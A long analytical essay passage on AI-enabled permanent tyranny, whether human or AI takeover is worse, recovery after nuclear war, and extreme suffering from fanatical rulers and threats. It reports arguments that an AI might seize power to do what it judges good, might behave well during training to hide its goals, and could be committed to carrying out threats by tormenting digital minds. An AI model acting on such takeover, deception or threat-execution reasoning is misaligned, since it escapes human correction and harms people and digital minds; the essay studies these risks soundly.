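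AI could also replace the people who might defect. Ben Ali's officers could change sides, but an army of AI systems trained to follow the founder's goals would have no reason to. 80,000 Hours points out that strikes and uprisings would also lose their effectiveness. The government could test every new AI system against the founding copy before giving it any power, and shut down any that behaved differently.

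Finally, a world government would have no outside rivals, which would also make the other protections easier to maintain. A regime with rivals has to keep improving its AI, and each improvement could change the AI's goals. A world government could keep using a system that worked.

On this account, a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent opponent could still end the regime, but ordinary decay could not. But the founder would first have to gain control of the world. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because several unlikely steps would have to occur before such a regime could exist.

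### What might still bring it down

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any social order could be permanent for a species that reproduces. He argues that over tens of thousands of generations, traits that helped people thrive under the regime, including an ability to resist or subvert it, would spread through the population. Bad marriages and the chance mixing of genes would also soon give the regime's founder heirs without his talents or ambitions. Miller asked for a plausible account of how a global tyranny could last more than a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years.

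His objection is strong against a human dynasty, but he makes an exception for AI rulers that are somehow immune to evolution and learning, which is the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Evolution among the subjects might not help them either. If the regime stopped rebels from having children, obedience would spread instead of resistance. Econlib quotes a passage in which Caplan imagines a totalitarian government using genetic tests to find likely dissenters. With enough control over reproduction, such a government could also breed them out.

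Miller replies that rulers would have little reason to keep a population of docile humans when machines could do the work. This is only partly reassuring, because a ruler with no use for his subjects might get rid of them.

Rivalry inside the regime is a more immediate threat. In military dictatorships, where officers share power, Geddes and her colleagues found that the leader had about a 16 to 20 percent chance of being ousted each year. Three executives who seized power together would also have reason to fear one another. They could try to remove this danger by giving a single AI system goals they had all agreed on. If they succeeded, their rivalry would have made the lock-in happen sooner. If they fought first, they might destroy the regime and perhaps much outside it.

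Technical failure is harder to rule out than low rates of copying error suggest. In *The control problem*, a forum discussion of whether anyone can keep advanced AI safe, one critic objects that error correction does not protect every level at which a system operates. It can keep a file of instructions unchanged, but it can't check whether the instructions were right. A founder might order his system to protect his family, and after enough generations nearly everybody alive could be his descendant. Every copy of the system would then have to work out what the order meant, and they might all make the same mistake.

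The regime could test responses in simulations before acting, which would catch some of these errors. It would probably miss an error that every copy made, since the same systems would be judging the results. But a serious failure wouldn't necessarily free anybody. It might leave people under an AI system that no longer followed any human's wishes, or kill them when automated farms and power stations stopped working.

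A ruler could also give up power voluntarily, but past rulers often made concessions because they were in trouble. Nygård and Knutsen (2015) give the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, who faced popular unrest and army mutinies in Zaire in 1991. He legalized other parties and promised free elections, then reversed the reforms a couple of years later, after he had shored up his support in the army. A ruler who never faced unrest would not have this reason to make concessions.

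He would also have less reason to fear reform. According to Geddes and her colleagues, 69 percent of dictators whose power was mainly personal went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after they fell. A ruler with a loyal AI army could free his subjects and still be safe, so a change of heart might be enough to bring reform. But if he had told the system to ignore any later orders that conflicted with his original goals, even he could not reform the regime.

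A dictator's death may determine how long his regime can still change course. *Why Dictatorships Fall* summarizes Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) as saying that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis for his regime if he held great personal power. To prevent that crisis, a dictator would have to fix his instructions before he died, leaving his successors no chance to reconsider them.

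None of these replies shows that AI lock-in would work, and nobody can test a system for a million years. But even a modest chance that it would work matters much more than the historical failure rates. Suppose lock-in has a 10 percent chance of working, and a world dictatorship without it would be as fragile as a monarchy. The dictatorship then has about a 10 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the chance that lock-in works. If L is −10 and a later free world would be worth 0.8, the takeover is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.28. Someone with that L should consider the takeover worse than extinction, even though the regime would probably fall. For anyone with an L above −7.2, the takeover would be better than extinction.

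### What a secure ruler might do

By one count, in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a hundred years, or more than a million a year. In a steady world population of eight billion where people lived to 80, about 100 million would die each year anyway, so a regime that killed at this pace would cause roughly one death in a hundred. This would be an unending atrocity, but L depends heavily on how the other 99 people lived, and the death toll is little evidence of that.

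80,000 Hours notes that a benevolent ruler could give everyone more wealth than the richest people have today. Even so, the world might fall well short of what it could have been. An enlightened Roman emperor with the same technology, for example, might have fed every slave well without ever thinking of abolishing slavery. A ruler could avoid some of these mistakes if he kept listening to people who disagreed with him, but nobody could force him to do so.

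An indifferent ruler wouldn't care whether his subjects lived or died. If feeding them took few resources and they stayed out of his way, he might leave them alone on a small part of the Earth and use the rest for monuments or computers. If he wanted their land, he might let them starve. A sadistic ruler would want them alive so he could hurt them, and he could use AI to create more victims.

How likely each kind is depends partly on who seizes power. Unscrupulous people have an advantage in a contest that rewards lying and betrayal, and 80,000 Hours thinks those willing to take power this way would quite likely have other bad traits. It also thinks it possible, though perhaps unlikely, that the winner would be an unusually capable person who took control reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

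On the other hand, a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less need for terror, since he would gain nothing by torturing prisoners to uncover plots or banning newspapers to prevent protests. But this argument applies only to rulers who are cruel because it is useful, and research on fanatical and malevolent rulers is mainly about those who enjoy cruelty, want revenge or believe that heretics deserve to suffer. Security would make such rulers freer to be cruel, since they would no longer need anyone's goodwill.

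The average value of a dystopia can depend almost entirely on these rare rulers. The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. The sadist creates a hundred victims for every person who would have lived in a flourishing world, and each victim's life is as bad as that person's life would have been good.

| Ruler | Chance | Value of the future | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 |
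| Indifferent | 69% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Sadistic | 1% | −100 | −1.00 |

L is about −0.72, although 99 percent of these dystopias would be better than extinction. If the chance of a sadist were 0.1 percent, and the chance of an indifferent ruler rose to make up the difference, L would be about 0.18. L changes sign when the chance of a sadist is about 0.28 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so people who agree about what a typical tyranny would be like can reasonably disagree about whether L is positive.

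The same numbers can be used to weigh the harm of selecting ruthless rulers against the benefit of making rulers secure. If security gave rulers less reason to repress people, and this raised the value of a world under an indifferent ruler from −0.1 to 0.1, L would rise by about 0.14. If the struggle for power raised the chance of a sadistic ruler from 1 percent to 2 percent, L would fall by about 1. The effect of security on ordinary rulers outweighs the effect of selection only if sadists capable of such extremes are very rare, or if they too would lose interest in cruelty once safe.

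### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that an AI takeover could be less bad than a human one because the AI might have no wish to hurt anybody. Overall, he leans toward thinking it would be less bad, but he calls the article a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

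Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and life in society still does when nobody is watching. Developers can monitor AI systems far more closely during training and reward them for being honest and kind. He thought the AI systems of early 2025 were already nicer, more patient and less selfish than most people.

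But the comparison has to be between the humans and the AI systems that would actually take over the world, and these wouldn't be average. Davidson acknowledges that this makes the AI look much worse, because a takeover suggests that its training has failed badly. People also know much less about what an AI might value than about what humans value, so the AI systems willing to seize power could have very bad goals.

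He cautions against giving this too much weight, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's rights than on its long-term goals. Developers might make an AI care about human welfare but fail to make it accept human control. It could then take over to do what it considers good.

Davidson expects a human who seized power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). He grants that such a person might behave better once secure. But humans are more likely than AI systems to want revenge or to enjoy causing pain, and Davidson thinks they are also more likely to blunder, for example when dealing with threats. A human ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid these blunders.

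Davidson is least sure about how developers will train future systems. Much of the training may consist of long tasks, such as writing software, that a computer grades automatically. This rewards an AI for being productive rather than kind, and an AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to humans.

Several replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong took up this point. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, thought Davidson was right if it is easy to give AI systems good values and wrong if it is hard. He expected training that rewards results to make it harder. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, one that was meant to identify tumors learned to identify measuring rulers instead. A third argued that a clever enough AI would behave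 well throughout training whatever its goals were, so we could infer little about them from its good behavior.

An AI takeover would be evidence that good values were hard to instill in AI. Suppose instilling them is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of an AI takeover is 5 percent if it is easy and 45 percent if it is hard. After a takeover, the chance that it was easy is only 10 percent. If the AI's future is worth 0.4 in the easy case and nothing in the hard one, its expected value is 0.04. A human dictatorship worth 0.2 on average would be clearly better, but one with a 1 percent chance of a sadistic ruler would be much worse, since the earlier table puts its value at −0.72. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends both on how hard it is to give AI good values and on how likely the worst human rulers are.

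One commenter argued that even a terrible dictator would probably confine the damage, because few people care what happens in other galaxies. In that case, places near him would be bad, but the rest of the universe might be fairly good. Another replied that a power-seeker would send out probes to collect all the matter he could reach, if only to prolong his own life, and would have no reason to leave any of it to free people.

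Others disagreed about whether a human ruler would keep humanity alive. One argued that almost nobody wants everyone dead, and that most human desires involve other people, even if only to make them cower. A critic answered that past conquerors needed followers, but a dictator who could replace his subjects with more entertaining AI companions might kill over 95 percent of them. The critic thought Hitler might have done so with the same power.

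The first commenter still thought this would be far better than extinction, because the survivors' world might one day change. Russell makes the same argument, but it is weak if the dictator has used AI to preserve his goals after his death. Whether survival is better than extinction then depends on how the survivors live.

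## Whether civilization would recover from a war short of extinction

Russell expected people to come through a dark age as their ancestors had, and anyone who would rather risk a great war than a permanent tyranny relies on a similar hope. In the earlier worked example, R represents this hope as the value of a conflict with survivors. For R to be high, enough people must survive, they or their descendants must restore agriculture and industry, and the new society must have decent values and institutions and avoid repeating the disaster. Scientists have modeled the famine after a nuclear war in some detail. There is less evidence about how long industry would take to return, and very little about whether a rebuilt society would be better or worse than ours.

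### How many people would survive

In a nuclear war, hunger could kill many more people than the explosions. If city fires are intense enough, some of their soot rises into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out and it can block sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modeled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half the grain that livestock now eat.

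| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last figure is about 80 percent of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which used 2010 data. If the same proportion died today, about 1.6 billion people would survive. In this scenario, the world's croplands cool by up to 15°C, and calories from major crops fall by around 90 percent three to four years after the war.

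How people use and share food could matter as much as the weather. Xia and colleagues found that the largest war they modeled between India and Pakistan could leave 2.5 billion people to starve, but that the same harvest would be enough for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared equally across the world. In the worst war they modeled, total food would fall by about 77 percent, and an equal share would be roughly 650 calories a day, too little for anyone to live on.

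These estimates could be too high because they leave out changes in farming, such as switching to hardier crops, or too low because they leave out the loss of fuel and fertilizer. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, gives no death toll because its committee did no modeling. The committee found large uncertainties at every step, including how much of a modern city would burn, how high the soot would rise and how quickly rain would remove it, and these accumulate from one step to the next. The largest scenario it suggested for future studies has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's worst war. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) reports that scientists are divided about the effects. It seems reasonable to treat five billion deaths as a serious possibility, but not as a forecast.

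Food that needs little sunlight could save many lives. Xia and colleagues list mushrooms, seaweed, insects, sugar from plant fiber, and protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen. They think it would be hard to produce enough of these by the second year, when stores would have run out. Governments could help by building pilot factories and planning rationing before any war, though the rationing plans might fail if those governments broke down.

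A war fought with AI weapons would not necessarily burn cities. The famine estimates apply only if a war like the one imagined at the start, which left six billion survivors, turns nuclear.

### Whether the survivors could die out later

Luisa Rodriguez considered three catastrophes in which civilization collapses and estimated the chance that humanity would die out within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all of the world's systems for food, water, power and government for more than six months.

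| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than survival. The human species could probably recover from a group of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. One to two billion people already grow their own food as subsistence farmers, and others could learn during what she calls the grace period, when shops and warehouses would still hold food, tools and medicine. If 800 million people survived, she expects these supplies would last about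 one to ten years.

Well-equipped people have died in places where others lived comfortably. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died after becoming stranded in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have books and could learn from farmers. She found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge that several lost expeditions had needed. Practicing a skill while hungry is much harder than reading about it, but only some of the survivors would have to succeed.

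Much of her argument depends on there being many separate groups. Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is only about one in 3,000. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that something kills every group, such as a disease that persists in wild animals, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations understate the danger when groups share risks. She also says that she spent only an hour or two on some parts of the question, so her conclusions are informed first guesses.

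### Regaining agriculture and industry

If survivors kept some working power stations, farms and schools, they might rebuild within decades. The harder case is one in which they fell back to hunting and gathering. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to return from there to an industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds together three stages:

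- from foraging to settled farming, perhaps 500 to 2,000 years;
- from early farming to a complex state such as medieval England, about 2,500 years;
- from there to modern industry, about 500 years.

The first estimate draws partly on a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to trace populations over the past 30,000 years. Most of the declines they found took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster from later ones. Jehn notes that modern civilization may therefore recover more slowly, because it has been through few declines.

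His figures describe how long people took when they had to invent everything. In an unfinished draft from 2020, Rodriguez guessed that surviving tools, books and materials would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first time, and gave a best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years. One commenter thought 200 years would be enough. Unlike the Athenians, people who had seen aircraft wreckage and engine diagrams would know what to aim for.

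R depends mainly on whether industry returns at all. Whether that takes 200 or 5,000 years would matter greatly to the people living through it, but it hardly affects R, because even 5,000 years is only 0.0005 percent of a billion-year future.

Rodriguez's draft puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent. She got this figure by assuming that only a natural extinction could prevent recovery, and that the yearly risk of one is about 1 in 870,000. If there is also a 20 percent chance that people get stuck at a medieval level forever, the chance of recovery can't be higher than 80 percent. She now thinks stagnation is more likely than she did then, mainly because severe global warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years. She also warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong.

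There is more historical evidence that farming would recover than that industry would. People developed agriculture independently in several parts of the world, so they could probably do it again after a war if the climate were suitable. The industrial revolution began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Jehn notes that historians still disagree about why. He thinks recovery to a pre-industrial society is likely within a few thousand years, but is quite uncertain about anything beyond that.

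### Fuel, metals and lost knowledge

Britain industrialized with coal that lay near the surface. People have since burned much of the easily reached coal and oil, and a society without modern machines could not drill under the sea for the rest. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that every civilization inevitably uses up the easiest resources to get, which might dramatically reduce the next one's chance of flourishing. Phosphate for fertilizer raises the same problem, because farmers have spread much of the best rock on fields and rain has carried it into lakes and the sea.

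Metals may be easier to find, because a ruined city contains huge quantities of refined steel, copper and aluminum that survivors could melt down instead of mining poor ores. Charcoal could provide the heat, and Brazil still makes some of its iron this way, but each tonne of charcoal takes several tonnes of wood. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, a collection of interviews with experts, Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, explains how people could recover without much coal or oil. Waterwheels, wind turbines and salvaged generators could supply power, though probably less at first.

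Expensive energy could prevent recovery, not just slow it. If output grows by 0.5 percent a year but population grows by 1 percent, people become poorer until hunger or disease stops the population from growing. Britain's output eventually grew faster than its population, and coal probably helped. A society without coal might need a lower birth rate to do the same. One reader of Jehn's article thought industry might never return without cheap fossil fuel. Another replied that some coal is still easy to reach, and pointed to Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter on collapse and recovery for a fuller discussion.

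Knowledge can also disappear. When the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. Only a few palace clerks had known how to write, and their work keeping accounts ended with the palaces. Modern knowledge is much safer in one way, because libraries all over the world have copies of basic science and engineering books. But making a computer chip depends on thousands of specialists whose skills no book fully describes. Rodriguez thinks recovery would become much harder once everyone who had run the old systems was dead.

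In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought civilization would very probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people, like Parfit's war. One of his main worries was depleted coal, which he saw as a further reason to leave coal in the ground. His optimism is plausible if the climate recovers and 80 million people survive with their libraries, but less so if the war also leaves a dangerous disease or a much hotter climate.

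### Whether the new society would be decent

The Black Death is the closest historical example of a sudden loss of life on the scale of a modern nuclear war. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and populations took around two centuries or more to recover. Governments and universities kept operating, and European technology kept developing. But the plague left buildings, tools and farmland intact, so survivors had more land and equipment per person, whereas a nuclear war would destroy much of what survivors would need.

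The political effects of the Black Death differed from place to place. In England, laborers became scarce and could demand higher wages. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, but serfdom still gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, landlords instead tightened their control over peasants during the following centuries. Similar losses can therefore leave people more or less free, depending partly on who holds power afterward.

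Past collapses of states give similarly mixed evidence. In *Theories and Models*, Roman cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. This definition does not imply that ordinary people are worse off. When an empire collapsed, peasants may have lost roads and courts but also escaped taxes and conscription.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which a few people dominate the rest and control their labor and resources. Such societies tend to arise where rulers can seize and store food, monopolize weapons and prevent people from leaving. Stored grain, for example, is easy to tax. When a Goliath fell, many of its subjects escaped forced labor and their rulers' wars. Kemp notes that people in former Roman lands grew taller after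 the western empire collapsed, which suggests that they ate better or were ill less often. Most surviving written accounts came from elites, who had the most to lose, so they may make collapse look worse than it was for farmers.

This is good evidence that losing a state can sometimes improve lives, but averages among survivors leave out the people who died. The improvements may also be temporary, because another Goliath can grow if a recovering society stores grain and arms its rulers again.

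Kemp does not want modern civilization to collapse. A Roman farmer could go on farming without Rome, but most people today depend on distant strangers for food, electricity and medicine. A falling regime today might fight with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases instead of swords. Because states now depend so much on one another, a collapse could also spread everywhere at once instead of staying regional as past ones did. Kemp thinks people can still prevent this by reducing nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions and by making their societies more democratic.

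The two halves of his argument affect R in opposite ways. The record of past collapses gives some reason to hope that survivors could build freer societies, but modern weapons and dependence make it less likely that they would get the chance. A society that rebuilt its industry also might not recover good values. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, a second industrial civilization could practice slavery.

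### Recovering again and again

Suppose civilization collapses seven times and has a 90 percent chance of recovering each time. The chance that it recovers every time is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Small changes in the chance of each recovery have a large effect on this result. At 95 percent per collapse, the chance of recovering every time is about 70 percent, and at 99 percent it is about 93 percent.

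This assumes that every recovery is equally likely. If each civilization uses up resources that the next one needs, the chance of recovery might fall from 90 percent to 80, then 70, and so on down to 30. The chance of recovering all seven times would then be less than 2 percent. But survivors might also get better at recovering, by keeping seed stores and building things they can repair. Riris and colleagues found that ancient societies got better at recovering.

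Nobody knows whether civilization would collapse seven times, or even twice. David Manheim suggests that growing complexity may inevitably make societies fragile, in which case avoiding one kind of war would not be enough to prevent collapse. The twentieth century offers evidence on both sides. The First World War led governments to found the League of Nations, but a worse war began 21 years after the first ended. The great powers then avoided a third, partly because they feared nuclear weapons and perhaps partly by luck.

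Even if collapses came 5,000 years apart, seven collapses would take only 35,000 years, leaving nearly all of the billion years for the next failure. So R depends heavily on whether some recovered society makes itself permanently safe, as in the earlier calculation about repeated wars.

### What AI could change

No society with advanced AI has ever collapsed, so any account of how AI would affect recovery is speculative. The studies of recovery described here do not model that effect.

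The clearest possible benefit of AI is preserving knowledge. Someone with a solar panel and a laptop could ask a downloaded AI model how to purify water, treat an infected wound or build a lathe, and ask again when the first attempt failed. This would help with practical problems that books leave out. But the model would sometimes be wrong, and most laptops would stop working within a decade or two. Making new ones requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. AI would probably help most in the early years, while some engineers were still alive.

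If some robots, factories and data centers survived, they could also speed up rebuilding. If a war reduced the world economy to a sixteenth of its former size, recovery would take about 94 years at 3 percent growth a year. If machines that built more machines could raise growth to 20 percent, it would take about 15 years. Survivors would have far less time to lose their skills, but also less time to improve their institutions before the most dangerous technology returned. Someone might also use an AI model that had helped survivors make antibiotics to make a pathogen.

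The weapons of an AI war could outlast the governments that launched them. Abandoned drones would run out of power and parts, so most would threaten survivors for only months. Automated factories that kept making and repairing weapons would be much more dangerous, though they would need mines, power stations and transport that could run without people. Surviving AI systems might also compete with people for the remaining electricity and land.

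An engineered disease could do more lasting harm. If it spread unnoticed or lived on in animals, it would threaten many of Rodriguez's scattered groups at once and give them a strong reason to stay apart. Even if it killed few people after the first years, it could keep survivors from forming the large towns in which people specialize and trade.

The war might also have a winner. If one country kept its data centers and an army of AI systems while its rivals starved, it could offer them food in return for obedience, and they would have little power to refuse. Production could then recover completely while most people lived in a permanent dystopia. Victory does not have to end this way. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it helped to rebuild West Germany and Japan instead of ruling the world. But it would have needed millions of soldiers to occupy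 the world, whereas a government with an AI army might not.

### Putting a value on R

R is the chance of recovery multiplied by the quality of the recovered future, where a flourishing future has a quality of 1. Recovery requires both survival and the return of industry. Quality depends on the new society's values and institutions and on its chance of avoiding another disaster. The inputs in this table are invented, but they show how much several moderate doubts can lower R. The last column uses the earlier worked example, in which concentration's advantage was 0.16 + 0.08L − 0.19R.

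| View of recovery | People survive | Industry returns | Value of the new society | It avoids another disaster | R | Concentration is better if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 99% | 95% | 0.95 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Doubtful | 99% | 85% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.54 | −0.72 |
| Bleak | 95% | 50% | 0.6 | 50% | 0.14 | −1.7 |

Someone with the doubtful view thinks humanity would almost certainly survive and would probably regain industry, but still values the outcome at only about half of a flourishing future. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft guessed that a global catastrophe of this kind would reduce humanity's long-term potential by roughly 10 percent, allowing for worse values as well as failed recovery, which would put R at about 0.9. That figure is defensible for a war that leaves several countries intact, but it looks too high for one that ruins every country, because even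 a full technological recovery would only return people to the dangers we face now.

The table also leaves out the possibility that a victor locks in his rule. If the chance of this is v, and R would otherwise be 0.54, the war's value becomes 0.54(1 − v) + vL. When v is 10 percent and L is 0, the value is about 0.49, so the possibility makes little difference. When L is −10, the value is about −0.51. For someone who values permanent tyranny at −10, the war is worse than extinction if v is above about 5 percent.

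## Whether concentrated or divided power would cause more extreme suffering

A permanent tyranny or a great war could be far worse than most of the values used so far if it led to torment on an enormous scale. People who rank extreme suffering as worse than extinction worry most about this. Either concentrated or divided power could cause such suffering. A single world ruler could be a sadist whom nobody could stop, while rival powers might torment victims to force concessions from each other, or mistreat workers to keep up with competitors. So these people can't choose between concentration and diffusion until they know how extreme suffering is most likely to arise.

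DiGiovanni divides s-risks into agential, incidental and natural ones, which helps in comparing concentrated and divided power. Agential s-risks could come from a cruel ruler or from a threat that one power carries out against another. Incidental s-risks could come from the pursuit of cheap labor or from detailed simulations of evolution. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, probably depend less on how many powers there are than on whether any of them cares. A single ruler could relieve the suffering of wild animals everywhere, or spread wildlife to thousands of planets without thinking about the animals.

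### Malevolent and fanatical rulers

DiGiovanni, citing a 2020 article by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, warns that future rulers might cause harm deliberately, as past dictators did. Researchers call people malevolent if they have strong traits such as psychopathy, narcissism or sadism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) describes a different danger. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. The most dangerous have all three characteristics, since a Nazi who was open to evidence, for example, might change his mind.

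A malevolent ruler is usually selfish, so others may be able to bargain with him, but a fanatic may sincerely believe that his enemies deserve to suffer and regard any bargain as a betrayal. Stalin and Hitler were probably both malevolent and fanatical. Wise AI advisers might not reform such people. In an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them, and that some malevolent people see empathy as weakness and wouldn't want to change.

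Althaus and his co-authors also asked people in six countries about eternal punishment. They counted respondents who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. The share was 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures are shaky because only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents met the conditions for inclusion, and some of those may have clicked through without much thought. Few people would act on such an answer today, but a ruler with obedient AI might be able to do so just by giving an order.

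### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Of the other two, they attribute King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between states. The ten atrocities killed about 181 million people, or 68 percent of all deaths in the 116 events that each killed more than 100,000.

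The list covers only intentional mass killing. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excludes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward, which Althaus and his co-authors consider unintended. They also split the Second World War into three entries. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the eight to seven. The death tolls are also uncertain. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) estimates that mass killings have caused 80 million to 200 million deaths since 1900.

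The classification is a bigger problem than the numbers. Althaus and his co-authors, who say they aren't historians, called an atrocity fanatical if they thought fanaticism was among its handful of most important causes. Such an atrocity might still have happened without fanaticism. A commenter on the essay compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The Mongols, for instance, wanted an empire and didn't think their enemies were evil. The commenter instead blamed imbalances of power, because the Mongols and the European colonizers were much stronger than their victims.

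Althaus and his co-authors replied that wars are more likely when several sides are about equally strong, and that the years of American dominance after 1990 were unusually peaceful. They thought the values of whoever holds power matter most. The commenter answered that values can change, so a powerful ruler is safe only if others can still restrain him.

*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) offers some support to both sides. Using data for 1800 to 2020, Eswaran found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities. But in his model the basic motive is to gain territory, and a shared identity adds to that motive.

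None of this evidence compares one world ruler with many, because all ten atrocities took place in a world of many states. Rivalry between states helped cause some of them, and foreign armies ended others, including the Holocaust. Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering. North Korea's government has caused only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, by the essay's account, but most of the country's 26 million people live in misery.

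### One ruler or a hundred

Suppose any ruler has a 1 percent chance of being a sadist who uses everything he controls to create suffering. If one person rules the world, there is a 1 percent chance that a sadist controls all of it. If a hundred rulers each hold a hundredth of the world, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is a sadist, but sadists will probably hold only a hundredth of it in total. The expected share of the world under a sadist is 1 percent either way.

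On these numbers, people who give suffering extra weight have no reason to prefer either arrangement. People with a strict threshold view might prefer the single ruler, even though they are often the most afraid of tyranny, because a sadist would then be less likely to rule anywhere.

In practice, one ruler and a hundred rulers probably wouldn't produce the same expected suffering. If the struggle for sole control favored ruthless people and raised the chance of a sadist winning from 1 percent to 3 percent, it would triple the expected suffering. With a hundred rulers, neighbors might also rescue a sadist's victims.

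But other powers might be unable or unwilling to stop fanatics. North Korea deters invasion with an economy of only about $30 billion a year, partly because it has nuclear weapons. Althaus and colleagues think defense could become even easier after advanced AI or the settlement of space. They also point out that the United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, and might have stayed out if Japan had not attacked it. Fanatics could therefore keep a small part of the universe permanently, and even 1 percent might be enough for astronomical suffering.

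### Why a threat might be carried out

Divided power adds the danger of conflict, which a single ruler would mostly avoid because he would have no rivals on Earth to threaten or fight. Althaus and colleagues call threats that arise from conflict a main source of agential s-risks, citing Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which deals with conflict between advanced AI systems. It may seem odd that anyone would carry out such a threat after the victim has refused to give in, since doing so leaves the threatener worse off.

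Two hypothetical powers, North and South, are each run largely by AI. South cares about digital minds and North does not. North demands some of South's resources and threatens to torment a million digital minds if South refuses. The invented numbers below are each power's gains and losses by its own values.

| What happens | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| North makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| South gives in | +10 | −10 |
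| South refuses and North carries out the threat | −2 | −50 |

Once South has refused, North would do better to drop the threat and avoid losing 2. South knows this, so it will ignore an ordinary threat. North can make the threat believable by handing it to an AI system that will carry it out automatically and that nobody can recall. If North thinks there is an even chance that South will give in, this commitment has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2, or 4. The commitment is worthwhile whenever that chance is above one in six.

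South may refuse even if it believes the threat. If it gives in, five other powers may make the same demand, and giving in to all six would lose it 60. If it refuses, it loses 50 once, provided the others then conclude that threatening South is pointless. So North commits itself, South refuses, and the system torments a million minds, although both powers would have preferred that North never made the threat.

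If South could have proved beforehand that it would never give in, North would have expected to lose 2 by making the threat and so would not have made it. But each might have hurried to commit itself before the other could. If both had committed themselves before either learned what the other had done, North would still have carried out the threat. South's compassion also made it a target, since North could not have used the suffering of digital minds against a power that didn't care about them.

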